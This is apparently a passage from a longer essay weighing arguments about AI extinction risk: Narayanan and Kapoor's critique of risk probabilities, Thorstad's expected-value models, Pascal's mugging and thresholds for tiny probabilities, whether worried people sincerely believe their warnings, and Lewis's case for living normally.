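Someone might think an AI catastrophe is possible but refuse to act on a probability that nobody can justify. This is the main argument of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that there is no record or theory from which to calculate the risk, and they cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%.

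Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record proves little about their accuracy on rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If all probabilities are equally common, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

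An expected-value calculation can use an uncertain estimate. If a person gives equal weight to a 0.01% risk and a 10% risk, she should act on their average, about 5%. Treating the risk as zero would mean being certain that both estimates are wrong.

Even the lower estimate justifies some spending. If the risk over the coming decade were 0.01%, removing all of it would be worth $340 billion to Americans. Spending $10 billion on safety research would then be worthwhile if it removed 3% of that risk, but spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $3 trillion, more than removing the whole risk would be worth.

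Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept cheap measures, and favour research on AI risks, early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers because these would help whatever the true risk turned out to be. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one stolen model or failed safeguard could do far more damage. They also argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

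One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. This is a principle about liberty, and it can also be used against AI companies, since a person who never agreed to let anyone build superintelligent AI might reasonably ask the builders to prove that it is safe. The disagreement is then about who may impose a risk on whom, so better forecasts would not settle it.

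### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that the risk is high and that future people matter as much as present ones. He denies that reducing the risk must therefore be enormously valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model in which each century of human life has the value *v* and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

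*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r*

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if existential risk is 20% a century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they are. The chance of extinction this century falls by *f × r*. Surviving the century is worth *v/r*, since humanity gets both this century and the future beyond it. The gain is

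*f × r × v/r = f × v*

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the level of risk cancels out. A cut of one percentage point is worth a tenth as much at a risk of 20% as at 2%, because the future it protects is shorter.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10 million billion future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's figure refers to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about two in a million per century. If today's risk is 15–20% a century, as some people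 estimate, it would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay there.

Thorstad also recalculates an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological disasters by a relative 1%, and assumed humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes, and then assumes the programme can affect only the present century. The table gives the cost of saving one year of life.

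| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | With a total risk of 20% per century | If the programme also affects only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–2% | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |
| 0.00016–0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |

The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100, so the programme goes from a bargain to worse value than malaria nets in every row. Thorstad's remaining criticism is that such estimates leave out changes in population. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below the billion Bostrom assumed.

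Defenders of the large estimates can reply that the present danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 centuries of human life, and halving the present risk is worth about 100. Thorstad considers this scenario poorly supported. But if it has even a 10% chance of being right, halving the risk is worth about ten centuries, 20 times as much as in his simple model. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that anyone nearly certain that humanity will not last a billion years is overconfident.

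Thorstad's criticisms are far less damaging to the case for protecting people already alive. Halving a 20% risk would save 830 million living people in expectation, whatever happens in later centuries. He accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so. His work is a good reason to compare AI safety with malaria nets using ordinary arithmetic, and to reject the idea that AI safety must be better by an enormous margin.

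### Pascal's mugging

Richards and colleagues compare the case for acting on AI risk to Pascal's wager, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Pascal argued that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of eternal happiness, an infinite reward, outweighs everything else.

Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named and Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009, creates the same problem without infinity. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal puts the chance that the man is honest at one in a quadrillion. The stranger then offers thousands of quadrillions of happy days of life, so the expected value of paying exceeds the value of the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value, he must hand over the wallet even though he is practically certain to lose his money.

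In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the reward. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. Monton sets the threshold at about one in two quadrillion.

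Other philosophers have found serious difficulties with this idea. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has at least one of three unattractive features. Suppose a woman is certain to live one more year. Someone offers her a 99.9% chance of ten years instead, and she accepts. He then offers her a hundred years, at 99.9% of the previous probability, and continues in the same way. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them she has only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving the week.

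If she is glad to end up with the final gamble, she is reckless. If she refuses one of the exchanges however large the reward, she is timid, because she gives up an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. If she likes every exchange but prefers her original year to the final gamble, her preferences are circular. In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis gives everyday examples of the first two faults. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to celebrate a lottery win in advance, and timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shop.

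Someone who ignores probabilities below Monton's threshold is timid, since at some point a tiny drop in probability makes even the largest reward worthless to her. Her choices also depend on how finely she describes the possibilities. A 10% risk of an AI disaster consists of countless detailed stories, each with a minute probability, and if she ignored every story she would ignore the whole risk. One remedy is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends of the ranking. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including this one, either brings back the extreme conclusions it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences.

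Petra Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of trades that each seem fine to them but together guarantee a loss. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argues that it is better to accept the strange conclusions about tiny probabilities, because rejecting them would make our choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient India. Philosophers have not agreed on how to solve the problem that Pascal's mugging poses for expected-value reasoning about tiny probabilities and enormous stakes.

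The estimates of AI risk that worry people are far from those extremes. The table compares several probabilities with the two thresholds.

| Probability | Size | Above Buffon's threshold? | Above Monton's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, on estimates of 1% to 25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Shulman and Thornley's package prevents a global catastrophe | At least 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
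| One vote decides a US presidential election | 1 in 60 million | No | Yes |
| A $1,000 gift prevents extinction, in the free-riding example | 1 in 10 billion | No | Yes |
| Pascal's mugger keeps his promise | As small as you like | No | No |

A government deciding whether to fund a large programme can't dismiss a 10% risk as a case of Pascal's mugging, where a tiny probability is made to matter by multiplying it by an enormous stake. A chance of 1% to 25% is large by the standards of insurance or road safety, and billions of deaths would be bad enough to justify concern without counting an infinite number of future lives.

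An individual's effect may be so small that she could ignore it under Buffon's threshold. But 100 million people who each gave $1,000 would remove the entire risk in the example, and none of them would give if each ignored her own effect. Kosonen discusses the objection that one person's influence is too small to count, and argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat the case for protecting the distant future. It seems more sensible to apply any threshold to what the whole group can achieve, though this doesn't show that a single gift is the best use of someone's money.

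### Whether worried people believe what they say

Some critics infer from behaviour that alarmed people are insincere:

1. Anyone who believed that AI might well kill everyone would do something drastic.
2. Hardly any of the people who say so do anything drastic.
3. Therefore they do not really believe it.

Richards and colleagues ask why people who fear extinction don't stop all AI research, outlaw the necessary chips or bomb data centres. They suspect most AI researchers would reject these measures, and conclude that the researchers recognise "at some level" that extinction is very unlikely.

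The first premise is the weak one, because someone can believe that AI is an existential threat without taking drastic action. Bombing a data centre could kill people, would discredit everyone who warned about AI, and would probably lead the owner to build a better-guarded one. A worried person can oppose it because it is wrong and wouldn't work. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can also sensibly keep her job. Some worried people, including Soares and his colleagues, do call for a halt.

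Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to believe something. On a dispositional account, to believe a claim is to be inclined to act, feel and reason as if it were true. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, sincerely agreeing with the claim is only one of these inclinations. A man may honestly say that the sexes are equally intelligent and still be surprised whenever a woman makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel thinks such a man neither clearly believes nor clearly disbelieves what he says.

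Many people who tell a pollster that AI may end humanity could be in this in-between state. They wouldn't be lying, and a news report about a rogue AI might frighten them, but they would never think about the risk when choosing a mortgage or a candidate. On a dispositional account, these people would only partly believe what they say, which is a weaker version of the critics' conclusion.

Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) distinguishes belief from alief, an automatic reaction that comes from habit and appearance and can persist when a person knows better. Visitors to the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, since otherwise they would not step onto it, yet many tremble as they cross. With AI the mismatch could be reversed. Someone could believe the danger is serious but react to an ordinary day as if nothing were wrong, and her routine would then be poor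 evidence of what she believes.

One could easily use Gendler's distinction to excuse any behaviour, so it needs a test. Habit should mostly govern things people do without thinking, such as leaving a pension contribution at its usual level. Beliefs should affect decisions that people stop to consider, particularly when acting on the belief requires little sacrifice. A worried engineer with two otherwise equally attractive job offers should prefer the company with safer AI practices, and a worried voter should choose between candidates she otherwise likes equally by their AI policies. If the belief makes no difference even in these cases, it is probably shallow or insincere.

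By this standard, it is hard to call Henry insincere, because he gives a third of his income to AI safety. The views the public gives pollsters seem less deeply held, since voters who think extinction is likely are barely more inclined than others to make AI a priority. But insincerity would not show that the risk is small, just as a smoker who tells his children that cigarettes kill is not wrong because he is a hypocrite.

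### The case for living normally

Many worried people carry on as before because they think this is the best way to live under threat. C. S. Lewis famously advised this in 1948, in *On Living in an Atomic Age*. He wrote that everyone was already going to die, and that the atomic bomb had only added one more way to die early. If the bomb was coming, he thought people should be working, reading, bathing their children and talking to their friends when it arrived.

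The economic case for continuing long-term projects resembles the case for saving under a risk of extinction. Suppose a student is training to be a doctor, and the training takes the same effort whether or not disaster comes before she qualifies. If a medical career would be worth twice that effort to her, she should continue unless the risk of disaster is above 50%. If it would be worth only 10% more than the effort, she should stop once the risk exceeds about 9%. A moderate risk should therefore make people drop the projects they were nearly indifferent about and keep most of the others.

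However, life may not be normal even if humanity survives advanced AI. The student might qualify as a doctor just as AI takes over most medical work. Even people who think extinction unlikely may therefore need to keep their skills and savings flexible, as Gleave does with his investments.

Constant worry also makes life worse. If fear spoils a tenth of every day for ten years, it takes away as much as losing one good year. A 10% chance of losing forty years is a larger expected loss, at four years, but worrying doesn't reduce it. Fear is useful only when it leads to action that might reduce the risk, and despair tends to prevent such action, because someone convinced that the end is certain has no reason to give, vote or do research to avert it.

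Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare excessive fear of AI to the fear of a healthy person who never goes outside because sunlight might cause cancer. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", and argue that AI takes up too much of it because films such as *The Terminator* have made the danger glamorous, while climate change, which has no comparable villain, gets too little. They add that not everyone has to worry about every threat, and that a scientist looking for a cancer treatment, for example, can leave climate change to others.

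They can't show that people worry too much about an AI catastrophe, because they don't estimate how likely one is. The Zurich experiments also found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms, which is evidence against a strict limit on how much people can worry. The division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody does the work, but it turns back into free-riding if everyone leaves the work to others.

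Lewis's advice is better suited to private life than to politics. It is a good reason for a person to keep bathing her children, but it does not justify a government neglecting the danger. People can also live normally while doing something about the danger. In the free-riding example, the whole programme cost $294 per American, and nobody would have to give up a career, a pension or a family to pay that.
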